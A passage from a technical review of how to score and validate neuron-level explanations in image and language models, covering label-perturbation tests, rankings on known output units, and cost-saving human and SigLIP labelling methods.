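Real units score far lower than perfect ones. To see how the tests work for them, we can write the four cells of the two-by-two table as shares of all images: a (active, with the concept), b (active, without it), c (inactive, with it) and d (inactive, without it). IoU is then a / (a + b + c).

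Extra labels fall on the same fraction, q, of the images in cells b and d. Those in b become hits, and those in d become misses, so on average

new IoU = (a + qb) / (a + b + c + qd)

The numerator grows by qb and the denominator by qd, so IoU rises if b / d is greater than the old IoU. The same condition applies to adding a concept to a formula with OR (see the section on precision and recall), and a set of random images can be seen as the least meaningful concept to add.

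At the top 0.5% of activations, this cannot happen to a unit that Network Dissection accepts. The share b is at most 0.005. An IoU above 0.04 is possible only for concepts that cover less than 12.5% of the pixels, so d is at least 0.87. The ratio b / d is then at most 0.006, far below the acceptance threshold.

Adding random labels can easily raise the IoU when a unit counts as active on its top 20% of images. Suppose a unit is active on 2,000 of 10,000 images, including 150 of the 500 that show a lamp. This is only 1.5 times the overlap expected by chance, but the IoU is 150 / 2,350 = 0.064, which is above the 0.04 threshold. The ratio b / d is 1,850 / 7,650 = 0.24, which is higher than the IoU, so adding random labels raises the score. Adding 500 random "lamp" labels produces about 97 new hits and raises the IoU to 0.090. Even if 400 of the 500 lamp images were among the unit's 2,000 active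 images, the random labels would raise its IoU slightly, from 0.190 to 0.192.

IoU therefore passes the extra-labels test only when the cut-off is strict enough for the unit and concept. This also helps explain the default labels that La Rosa and colleagues found for weak activations. When a large part of the dataset counts as active, adding almost any label raises the IoU in a search for the highest score.

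Removing labels always lowers IoU on average, but sometimes by very little. The unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels, all of them sky, has an IoU of 0.05 when sky covers 10%. If half of the sky loses its label, the overlap is 0.25% and the union 5.25%, so the IoU only falls to 0.048. When the concept is much larger than the active area, IoU nearly equals recall and has the same weakness.

This may be the reason for the poor result on the scene classifier's outputs. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the active fraction for each score by its performance on a few of the units, and a very small fraction would have this effect. For example, if a unit is active on five images, all from a class of 100 images, its IoU is 0.05. If half the labels are removed but three of the five active images happen to keep theirs, the IoU rises to 3 / 52 = 0.058.

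Removing correct labels raises accuracy whenever c is greater than a, that is, whenever the unit misses more than half of its concept.

### Whether a margin of 0.001 is fair

The scores have different scales, so a fall of 0.001 doesn't mean the same for each. Rescaling solves only part of this problem. It halves every fall in Pearson correlation, although Pearson still passes easily. MAD has no fixed range, so rescaling it depends on the values that occur in the experiment.

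Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on the ImageNet outputs with margins of 0.0001 and 0.01, and concluded that the margin mostly does not affect which scores pass. An exception is balanced accuracy with the concept as predictor, which passes both tests at 0.0001, falling for 97% and 99.8% of units, but at 0.001 falls for only 23% of units when labels are added. AUC with activation as the predictor also improves at 0.0001. It falls for 78% of units when labels are removed, up from 21% at 0.001, but this is still not enough to pass.

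They also suggest a definition without a fixed margin. A score passes if, for a perfect unit, it always falls by at least some positive amount that doesn't depend on how rare the concept is. Accuracy fails because its fall shrinks to zero as p does. They can prove the result only for scores with an exact formula, which they worked out for yes-or-no data. Pearson correlation also passes, because its fall for a perfect unit is always at least 0.29.

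For real units, a better comparison would be between the fall and the error in measuring the score. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide the error limits that this needs. With probability 1 − δ, a score from a random sample of images differs from its true value by at most

√(ln(2 / δ) / (2m))

where m is the effective number of images. For accuracy, m is the size of the probe dataset, N. For AUC, m is p(1 − p)N, and for IoU it is the number of images in the union. With 50,000 images, a perfect unit for a concept found in 0.1% of them, and δ = 0.05, the values are:

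| Score | Fall when labels are removed | Error limit |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | 0.00025 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy | 0.0005 | 0.006 |

Actual errors are usually smaller than these limits. Even so, IoU falls by more than twice its limit, while AUC falls by less than a hundredth of its limit. AUC and accuracy would still fail the test if this comparison replaced the fixed margin.

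The table also shows that a small error doesn't make a score useful. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy had the smallest error of five scores for both a common and a rare concept, yet it fails the label tests most clearly. Average precision can pass the tests but may still need many images with the concept. *Resolving power* (2023) warns that precision–recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and the classes are very unequal.

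### Why passing is not enough

Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and a bad score can easily pass them when the units are perfect. One such score divides the smaller of the active fraction and the concept frequency by the larger. A perfect unit scores 1, and halving or doubling the labels reduces this to 0.5, as with IoU. But the score does not depend on which images activate the unit, so a lamp unit would also score 1 for "tricycle" if tricycles were as common as lamps.

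Cosine similarity is a real example, since it passes both tests despite its sensitivity to a unit's average activation.

Statisticians have longer lists of requirements for a score. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) includes monotonicity, which means that correcting a mistake should improve the score. Accuracy meets this requirement because every corrected image raises it a little. The label tests are stricter because they also require the change to remain noticeable when the concept is rare.

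Another requirement, which *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) considers particularly important, is a constant baseline, meaning that unrelated predictions should have the same expected score whatever their frequency. Pearson correlation has a constant baseline of zero, but the chance value of IoU rises with the active fraction and the concept frequency. The paper proves that a score cannot have a constant baseline if a linear formula turns it into a mathematical distance. Since 1 − IoU is such a distance, no choice of cut-off will give IoU a constant baseline.

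Neither label test involves an unrelated concept, so neither can show this difference between Pearson correlation and IoU. A third test could replace the labels with an equal number of random ones and check whether the score falls to the same low value for every concept.

### Combining scores, and the tests in later work

Two scores that fail different tests can pass both when combined, as precision and recall do in F1. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the harmonic mean of the two directions of balanced accuracy also passed on both groups of units they tried. The mean of the two directions of AUC passed on the ImageNet outputs but narrowly failed on the hidden units of a ResNet-50, where it fell for 89% of units when labels were removed. Combining scores that fail the same test does not help. Precision and AUC with the concept as predictor both fail the extra-labels test, and their mean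 failed it too, falling for less than 20% of units.

Work on language models uses a similar pairing. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) sorts its scores into two kinds by the mistakes they penalise, and a description has to do well on both. For the first kind, a model writes new text that fits a feature's description, and the score is low if the description is too broad. The second kind measures whether the description matches text known to activate the feature, and is low if the description is too narrow.

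*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses people's judgements of whether images show a concept, and its score is Pearson correlation, which the researchers chose because it passes these tests. Earlier studies of this kind measured only precision, which needs far fewer ratings because people rate only the most active images. With correlation as the score, linear explanations were the best of the labelling methods overall.

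Other researchers still report scores that fail the label tests, usually next to one that passes. Bouanani and colleagues use mean activation, AUC and Pearson correlation, of which only the correlation passes both tests. They add AUC because mean activation does not show whether a unit also responds strongly to other things, but neither score penalises a label for being too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, and generated pictures of beagles activate it as strongly as pictures of other dogs, "beagle" scores as high as "dog" on mean activation and nearly as high on AUC.

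The problem is more serious when the same kind of score is used to search for labels. To avoid labels that are too specific, Zaigrajew and colleagues have a language model suggest a broader concept based on the three best labels. However, their method then compares the broader concept with those labels by mean activation, so it chooses the broader concept only if pictures of it activate the unit more strongly than pictures of the narrower ones.

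The label tests also assume that the data behind the score are sound. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines this assumption for language models by looking for structural shortcuts in the examples that automated evaluations use. If the examples that activate a feature differ from the others in format, a scorer can tell them apart without using the explanation. Changing the score's formula would not solve this problem.

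## Testing scores on units whose concept is known

The label tests check whether a score falls when a correct label gets worse, but a score can pass them and still rate an unrelated label above the right one. Measuring how often this happens requires units whose right label is known in advance, and the output units of a classifier come closest. Training raises the output for "tench", a freshwater fish and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, on photographs of tench and lowers it on all others. A good score should therefore rate "tench" above every other label for this unit.

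### How the test works

Oikarinen and colleagues use this test as the second experiment in NeuronEval. They calculate each score for every pair of unit and concept. A thousand output units and a thousand classes give a million pairs, of which only a thousand are correct. For each score, they rank all the pairs together and measure the area under the precision–recall curve. This is average precision again, with correct pairs in place of images that show the concept. The area is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong one, and close to 0 if the ranking is random.

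Ranking all unit-label pairs together is stricter than checking each unit's best label. Suppose one unit scores 0.9 for its correct label and 0.5 for a wrong one, while another scores 0.3 for its correct label and 0.2 for a wrong one. Both units' best labels are correct, but the wrong pair at 0.5 outranks the correct pair at 0.3, so the result is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A result of 1 means a single acceptance threshold could separate all correct labels from all wrong ones.

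The vision models are a transformer trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a concept-bottleneck model that detects 112 bird features, and a linear probe that detects the same features from CLIP's image vectors. The other two models are GPT-2 language models. The concept labels come either from annotations or from SigLIP, and two of the ImageNet settings add 400 broader categories, each with its own unit. For scores that need an active fraction or a similar parameter, Oikarinen and colleagues chose the value that worked best on a random 5% of the units and tested on the other 95%.

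The paper gives the number of settings as ten, eight and four in different places, but its averages match the ten in its detailed tables. Here are those averages, with the results for four of the settings:

| Score | Average | ImageNet classes | With broader categories | ImageNet classes, SigLIP labels | Bird features, bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.974 | 0.888 |
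| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.899 |
| Average precision, concept predicts activation | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.987 | 0.671 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.948 | 0.639 |
| Recall | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.680 |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.896 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.972 | 0.776 |
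| Average precision, activation predicts concept | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.920 | 0.398 |
| Precision | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.864 | 0.396 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.423 |

Pearson correlation ranks first or second in nine of the ten settings and third in the other. Without the language models, the averages are lower but the top four rows stay in the same order.

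### Why correlation does better than IoU

Scores that use the full range of activation did somewhat better. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because turning activations into yes-or-no values discards information, and because it is hard to find one active fraction that suits every unit.

The second reason fits the results better. All ImageNet classes have the same number of images, so one active fraction can suit every unit, and IoU does almost the same as correlation. The bird features range from uncommon (5% of photographs) to very common, so a single active fraction is too small for some units and too large for others. IoU falls to 0.639 there, while correlation stays at 0.888. The tuning can't have helped much either, because it used only about five units (5% of 112).

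The first reason is harder to reconcile with the table. Average precision with the concept as predictor comes third, although it needs an activation cut-off. AUC, the mean activation difference and average precision in the other direction need no cut-off, yet all three rank below IoU.

### Where the order changes

For the ImageNet classes with annotated labels, precision, recall, IoU and even accuracy all have the same result, 0.9989. The equal class sizes explain this. If every unit has the active fraction α, every concept has the frequency p, and x is the share of images in the overlap, then

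precision = x / α, recall = x / p, IoU = x / (α + p − x), accuracy = 1 − α − p + 2x

All four rise with x, so for the same α they rank the pairs in the same order. The annotated Places365 setting has the same problem, with nearly all the yes-or-no scores at 0.964. These two settings therefore can't be used to determine which of these scores is best.

The scores' results diverge when the broader categories are added. Precision does not distinguish a correct label from a broader one, and its result falls from 0.999 to 0.083. The mean activation difference hardly penalises labels that are too narrow, and its result falls to 0.187. This fall accounts for most of its poor average, since over the eight settings without broader categories it averages 0.830, slightly above IoU's 0.821.

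Precision also does badly on the bird features, as does average precision with activation as the predictor. An unrelated unit scores about p, the share of photographs with the feature, on either measure, so a feature found in half the photographs has a baseline of about 0.5 for every unit. This makes no difference when classes are of equal size, because they all have the same baseline.

When SigLIP supplies the labels for ImageNet or Places365, average precision with the concept as predictor always ranks first and correlation second. Average precision in this direction probably leads because it uses the whole ranking of SigLIP's probabilities, whereas IoU requires rounding them to yes or no. This makes it a good choice for researchers who label images with a model.

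AUC's rank depends heavily on how common the concepts are. It is second for the bird-feature units of the bottleneck model and third for those of the linear probe, but between seventh and fifteenth elsewhere.

Spearman correlation's 0.002 on the ImageNet classes is weak evidence about the score itself. For classes of equal size, Spearman should rise and fall with AUC unless many activations are tied, so it should rank the pairs in the same order and also reach about 0.94. The gap is further evidence that tied images received different ranks in an arbitrary order. SigLIP's graded labels have few ties, however, and Spearman still reaches only 0.021 with them, probably because it works poorly for rare concepts.

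The results for the linear probe are low for every score, and the best is 0.468, for correlation. The probe detects its features less accurately than the bottleneck model (90% against 97%), so some of its units may not match their supposed concepts well. Bird features also tend to occur together. If most birds with black wings also have black backs, a "black wing" unit will rate highly for "black back" whichever score is used.

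### How far the results apply to hidden units

Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on this comparison, since output units may differ systematically from hidden ones. One difference favours correlation, which handles extreme values poorly. They take activations after the final softmax or sigmoid, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. Hidden channels have no such upper limit, so the test doesn't measure how correlation performs with the extreme values they can produce.

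Yan and colleagues found another sign that output units are unusually easy test cases. They measured how far several scores stray from their true values in small samples. AUC strayed much less on the output units of a ResNet-50 than on simulated units, and they suggest this is because output units separate their classes so well.

A hidden unit may also have no single correct label. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge, from a unit's most activating images, whether the unit responds to one concept. The share of units that pass falls as the number of images rises from 2 to 50. Even the "known" labels of output units are imperfect, because ImageNet's annotations contain errors and ambiguity, as Oikarinen (2026) notes in *Beyond Top Activations*.

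The experiment is therefore better for ruling out poor scores than for choosing among the best ones. A score that cannot match a beagle output to "beagle" is unlikely to do better on a hidden unit, but correlation's lead over IoU may not hold for hidden units.

### Units with planted concepts

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built 85 artificial units to test MAIA, a system that labels units by running its own experiments. A text-guided segmentation model finds the planted concept in an image, and its confidence serves as the unit's activation. Some units respond to a single concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts ("trains OR instruments"), and some to one concept only when another is present (a dog with a leash).

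They used these units to compare labelling methods, not scores. For scores, the label tests already cover the likely mistakes, such as a label that is too narrow ("trains" alone) or too broad ("dog" without the leash).

Rott Shaham and colleagues test a label by generating seven images that fit it and seven that should not, then comparing the unit's activations on the two sets. Pictures of trains would fully activate the unit that responds to trains or instruments, so the label "trains" could score as well as "trains or instruments". The test would show that "trains" is incomplete only if the unrelated images happened to include instruments. Those images come from prompts based on the competing methods' labels, so a label's score depends partly on the labels it is compared with.

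*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) plants rules in more than 2,000 functions of numbers and text, not images. To check a verbal description, a language model picks which of three examples fits it. The two wrong examples come from other functions chosen at random, so a description that is much too broad can easily pass. Testing with the ImageNet classes without broader categories is lenient in the same way, because none of the wrong answers is nearly right.

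### How far to trust the best-scoring label

Most hidden units have no known concept to compare with, so researchers use statistics. A significance test gives the weakest guarantee. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), a unit labelled "bathtub" has a p-value below 0.00001. It is active on all the bathtub images, but also on 52% of the others. If one image in a hundred showed a bathtub, the unit's precision would be 0.02. A higher cut-off would help, since the median activation is 4.79 on bathtubs and 0.05 on other images, but the p-value alone does not show how often the unit is active on other images.

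*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) proposes a test that does ask whether a unit favours one concept, though for models of tabular data. For each concept, it finds the share of units that match the concept at least as well as this one does, and takes the negative logarithm of that share. The unit's selectivity for a concept is that concept's part of the total over all C concepts. If units and concepts were paired at random, the p-value would be

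p-value = (1 − selectivity)^(C − 1)

With 100 concepts, a selectivity of 0.1 gives a p-value of 0.00003, while a unit that spreads its total evenly has a selectivity of 0.01 and a p-value of 0.37. The formula assumes that the concepts are independent, but visual concepts often overlap. For example, a dog unit would divide its total among "dog", "pet" and "animal" and look less selective than it is.

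Yan and colleagues ask instead whether the best-scoring concept on one set of images would also be best on all the images the set came from. Their error limits for single scores, described in the previous section, can cover a whole list of concepts if δ is divided by the number of concepts. For Broden's 1,197 concepts this makes each limit only 1.7 times as wide. A close runner-up is a bigger obstacle. To guarantee that the best concept really is best, the limit must be no more than half the gap between their true scores, which for IoU requires

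images in the union = 2 × ln(2 × number of concepts / δ) / gap²

For 1,197 concepts and δ = 0.05:

| Gap in IoU | Images in the union |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,200 |
| 0.02 | 54,000 |
| 0.004 | 1.3 million |

The last gap is the one La Rosa and Gilpin found between the usual and the optimal formulas for ResNet-18. Even for the first gap, the researcher needs at least 215,000 images if the unit is active on 0.5% of images and the concept is equally common, because the union is then at most 1% of the dataset. Pixels from one photograph do not count separately, because the theorem assumes independent samples. These are worst-case figures, so a label tested on fewer images may still be right.

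Yan and colleagues also offer a more practical check, the bootstrap. They draw 100 new datasets from the probe dataset, each the same size as the original, by picking images at random with repeats allowed. They label the unit on each and count how often each label comes up. Instead of one label, the researcher can then report the smallest set of labels that covers, say, 90% of the runs:

| Network | Network Dissection: share of runs with the top label | Labels needed for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs with the top label | Labels needed for 90% |
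|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1.3 | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 | 54% | 5.6 |

For an average ConvNeXt unit, Network Dissection's most frequent label appears in barely a quarter of the runs, so a single run gives little information about the unit. Godfrey and colleagues had found few matched units in a ConvNeXt, and when no label matches a unit well, many labels have similar scores and any of them can come first. The check takes little extra computing time because all the runs can reuse the same activations. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time.

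Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, but the bound holds only if that concept is on the list and its true score is higher than all the others by a fixed margin. If "pet" is not on the list, every run could return "dog" for the "pets" unit.

Their proof also treats the 100 runs as independent experiments, although they all reuse the same images. If most of the lamps in the probe dataset stand on bedside tables, they will in nearly every run, and a unit that responds to the tables may be labelled "lamp" each time. A second dataset from a different source is a better check. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which units that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to respond to something completely different on another.

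## Working with incomplete or sampled concept labels

The scores that pass the label tests require more labels than most researchers can collect. To calculate IoU, recall or correlation, a researcher needs concept labels for the whole probe dataset, including the many images on which the unit is inactive. Precision requires labels only for the images on which the unit is active.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, a crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and three co-authors paid $0.004 for one person's rating of one image. At that price, three ratings for each of 50,000 images cost $600 for a single unit and label, and about $1 million for a few thousand units. Three ratings for each of a unit's top 15 images cost $0.18.

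Labelling a random sample takes less work than labelling every image, but it usually misses rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

### Studies that show people the top images

Most human studies therefore show people only the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only precision, so it cannot rule out a label that is too broad. Some studies ask one question about the whole group of images, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider a less exact version of asking about each image separately.

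In another design, people describe the top images in their own words, and the researcher measures how closely the automatic label matches their descriptions. This still tests the label only against the strongest activations, as Kopf and colleagues object in *CoSy*. It also assumes that each unit has one correct description, which is doubtful for a unit that responds to several unrelated things or to a pattern without a name.

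### Generated images

*CoSy* avoids labelling by using an image generator to make pictures from the unit's label, which count as showing the concept. The controls, which count as not showing it, are ordinary photographs, usually a balanced selection from the classes the network was trained on. The researcher runs both sets through the network and compares the unit's activations by AUC and mean activation difference (MAD). *CoSy* divides the MAD by the standard deviation of the control activations to adjust for each unit's scale.

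Kopf and colleagues checked three parts of this procedure. They first compared generated and real images of 50 ImageNet classes, using two generators and five prompts. The most detailed prompt produced the most realistic images, as measured by CLIP, and a poorly constructed prompt produced the least realistic. Close-up prompts worked well for objects, while a plain "photo of" prompt worked better for scenes.

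They then tested whether networks respond differently to generated and real images. For 50 output units in each of four classifiers, generated images of a unit's class activated it slightly more than real ones did, but the difference was small compared with how much it varied between classes.

Finally, they compared correct labels with random ones on output units. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels, depending on the network, and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct labels and close to zero for random ones. The scores can therefore be used to tell a correct label from an unrelated one, but a test with random classes is too easy to show whether they also work when the wrong label is nearly right.

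The main problem is that some control photographs also show the concept. Suppose a lamp unit has an activation of 1 on every lamp and 0 on everything else. The researcher generates 50 lamps and uses 10,000 control photographs, 500 of which contain a lamp that nobody has labelled:

| Score | All lamps labelled | Only generated lamps labelled |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (ties count as half) | 1 | 0.975 |
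| MAD (before dividing) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.29 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.09 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.09 |

The unit is perfect but scores poorly on correlation, precision and IoU. Missing labels hardly affect AUC and MAD, so researchers who use generated images have a good reason to choose those scores. However, as the missing-labels test showed, neither score would penalise a label that is too narrow, such as "desk lamp" for this unit.

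Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating recall from generated images and precision from human ratings of the top images. For a lamp unit, raters would reject the label "desk lamp" for any floor lamps among the top images. They would accept "household object", but most generated household objects would leave the unit inactive. Huang and colleagues had already combined generated and existing text in this way for language models, with F1 as the final score. Recall estimated from generated images may still be too high, because a generator tends to draw typical lamps and the unit may miss unusual ones.

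### Labels predicted by a vision-language model

The researcher can have a model such as SigLIP estimate how likely each existing image is to show the concept, including images that don't activate the unit, instead of generating new images. For the crowdsourcing study, SigLIP processed the whole dataset in about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and the researcher can reuse the results for every label.

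Even a low error rate can ruin the score when the concept is rare. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the images that show its concept, and each label has the same chance of being wrong. All three scores would be 1 with perfect labels:

| Concept frequency | Wrong labels | Precision | IoU | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
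| 10% | 23% | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

In the second row, 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, and the errors add about 500 false labels. These don't affect precision, which uses only the labels of the 50 active images. Human labels have the same problem, since the 23% in the last two rows is the crowdsourcing study's estimate of how often a single paid rater is wrong.

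A model's errors are systematic, and they are more common for some concepts than others. Oikarinen and co-authors measured how well SigLIP detected the concepts of 2,048 units. Its AUC was at least 0.99 for 1,059 of them, but below 0.6, close to guessing, for 217. Errors can also raise a score. If SigLIP labels wolves as huskies and the unit also activates on wolves, the label "husky" will seem to fit the unit better than it does.

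Correlation has one advantage over IoU: it doesn't change if all the model's estimates are too low or too high by the same amount or factor. IoU needs a cut-off to turn the estimates into yes-or-no labels. Bouanani and colleagues, for example, pass the similarity between image and label, which lies between −1 and 1, through a sigmoid function. By their formula, every estimate falls between 0.27 and 0.73. This barely affects correlation, but a cut-off of 0.5 for IoU would count any image with a positive similarity as showing the concept.

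### Top-and-random sampling

When each label is expensive, a researcher can label a small sample of inputs rather than all of them. A common design in work on language models takes half of the sample from the inputs that activate the unit most and the other half at random. This guarantees that the sample includes some inputs that activate the unit, but it greatly exaggerates how common they are.

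NeuronEval includes a version that samples 25 inputs from the top 0.2% by activation and 25 at random. In the extra-labels test, which randomly doubles the number of labels, correlation falls for 99.9% of units with uniform sampling but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. The difference arises because the extra labels rarely land in the top-and-random sample. For a concept found in 0.1% of images, the test labels about one in a thousand of the other images, so there is only a 2.5% chance that at least one of the 25 random images gains a label. The score then depends mostly on whether the active images contain the concept, much as precision does.

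Take a unit that is active on 100 of 50,000 images, all of them beagles, and the much broader label "animal", which covers 10,000 images. The true correlation is 0.09. The researcher labels 25 of the 100 active images and 25 of the 49,900 others, 5 of which turn out to show animals:

| | In the sample | Images each one stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, animal | 25 | 4 | 100 |
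| Inactive, animal | 5 | 1,996 | 9,980 |
| Inactive, no animal | 20 | 1,996 | 39,920 |

If all 50 images count equally, the correlation is 0.82, and "animal" looks like an excellent label. Weighting each image by the number of images it represents, which is one divided by its chance of being sampled, corrects this. The correlation calculated from the estimated totals is then 0.09, the correct value.

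Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate can still be very imprecise. Suppose the label is "hound", which covers the 100 beagles and 100 other dogs. The true correlation is 0.71. About 95% of the time, the 25 random images include none of the other hounds, so the estimate is 1. If one appears, it is weighted as 1,996 images, and the estimate drops to 0.21. To get a good estimate from a small sample, the researcher has to look for images that probably show the concept but do not activate the unit.

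### Choosing which images people rate

*Beyond Top Activations* does this with model-guided importance sampling. (A first version of the study appeared in 2025 as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. The figures here come from the final version unless stated otherwise.) The ideal is to choose each image with a probability proportional to its contribution to the correlation:

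ideal probability ∝ |standardised activation × standardised concept label|

Activation and concept label are each measured in standard deviations from their mean. An image that has a typical activation and doesn't show the concept adds almost nothing to the score, so people rarely need to rate it. Images that activate the unit strongly or show the concept add much more.

The concept labels are unknown before anyone has rated the images, so Oikarinen and the co-authors use SigLIP's estimates in their place:

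sampling probability = 0.8 × (probability based on SigLIP) + 0.2 × (uniform probability)

The uniform part limits the effect of SigLIP's mistakes by capping each image's weight at five times what it would be in a uniform sample. Without it, an image that SigLIP wrongly scores as irrelevant could have almost no chance of being chosen, and would get a very large weight if it were. The researchers then reweight the ratings as in the beagle example, so SigLIP affects the estimate's precision but does not bias it.

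This reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. These are the average relative errors of the estimated correlation when 180 images are labelled:

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Units | Uniform sampling | Model-guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
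| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| 0.99–1 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Even when SigLIP's accuracy is near chance, the method does no worse than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling has its largest errors on the concepts SigLIP recognises best, probably because many of them are specific and rare. Where no suitable model exists, choosing images by activation alone is still clearly more accurate than uniform sampling, though less accurate than using SigLIP.

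### Combining noisy ratings

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each task, a worker saw 15 images and selected those that contained the concept. To measure the workers' errors, the researchers used ten units matched to concepts that ImageNet labels, and collected nine ratings for each of 600 images per unit. Agreement between workers was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When three of the researchers rated some of the same material, their agreement was 0.77, so more careful raters would help.

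A majority vote among three raters reduces a 23% error rate to 13%, which is still far too high for a rare concept. The study instead uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the image shows the concept, given the ratings. This requires a prior, which is the probability before anyone has rated the image. It can be a fixed 5% or SigLIP's estimate for that image. With three raters, each wrong 23% of the time, the results are:

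| Ratings | Majority vote | Prior of 5% | SigLIP estimate of 50% | SigLIP estimate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three yes | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| two yes, one no | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.003 |

When the prior probability that an image contains the concept is 5%, two votes out of three are weak evidence, because most such results are mistakes on the many images that lack it. This method reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together with the sampling method, it cut the cost for 1,000 unit–label pairs by a factor of about 40, from $90,000 to $2,160.

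The last column shows the risk of using SigLIP's estimate as the prior. If SigLIP gives the concept a probability near zero, the result hardly changes even when three people agree that the concept is present. Reweighting does not correct for this, so SigLIP's errors can affect the final score.

### How the labelling methods ranked

The main study covered 100 units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. Three people rated each of 180 images for every unit and label. The researchers had chosen five labelling methods out of eight based on scores from SigLIP alone, and limited each to a single concept per unit. The average correlations were:

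| Method | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, 5% prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Linear explanations rank first in every column, as they did in the 2025 version with half as many images per label. Oikarinen and co-authors attribute this to the method's focus on the full range of activation.

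The version of linear explanations that uses SigLIP to choose its labels has a less certain lead over CLIP-Dissect than over the other methods. With the 5% prior, the difference between the two is not statistically significant on either network. With SigLIP as the prior, it is significant on both, but the prior may favour a method that also uses SigLIP.

A separate test that uses neither ratings nor SigLIP's priors gives the ranking some support. For each class in a new dataset, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation identified that class. Units chosen through linear explanations had the highest average AUC on all three datasets, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect ranged from 0.024 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to only 0.001 on the scenes of Places365.

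MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, did no better than the simpler methods. They work mainly from the images that activate a unit most, which can make their labels too specific, and the quality of their labels varies more from unit to unit. MAIA also cost about $65 for the 100 ResNet-50 units. Labelling the whole layer with it would take about 255 hours, compared with five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

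Network Dissection did not qualify for the human study. Its correlation in the SigLIP-based selection was 0.12 on the ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the transformer. Its Broden dataset has few of the animal species that matter in late layers of ImageNet models, and the transformer's units have no activation maps for the method to use. Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes.

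All the averages are low, although a few transformer units scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. Some units score low because they respond to several things, so no single-concept label can describe them well. One ResNet-50 unit, for example, is active on both trains and invertebrates. Rating errors also lower the scores, so the labels may be better than an average of 0.1 suggests.

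### When human ratings are worth the cost

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared human ratings with SigLIP's labels alone on the ten units with known concepts. SigLIP was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per unit and label with the 5% prior, or 100 ratings with SigLIP as the prior. They therefore recommend using SigLIP alone if the budget is below $0.40 per unit and label, the price of 100 ratings. Between 100 and 1,000 ratings, combining human ratings with SigLIP was the most accurate method. Above 1,000 ratings, or $4 per unit and label, human ratings without SigLIP's prior were the most accurate.

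These limits probably apply only to concepts that SigLIP recognises well. The researchers tested the ten units on ImageNet classes they had picked for being unambiguous. For textures or medical findings that SigLIP often misses, human ratings could be worth paying for at a much smaller budget, though medical findings would need expert raters.
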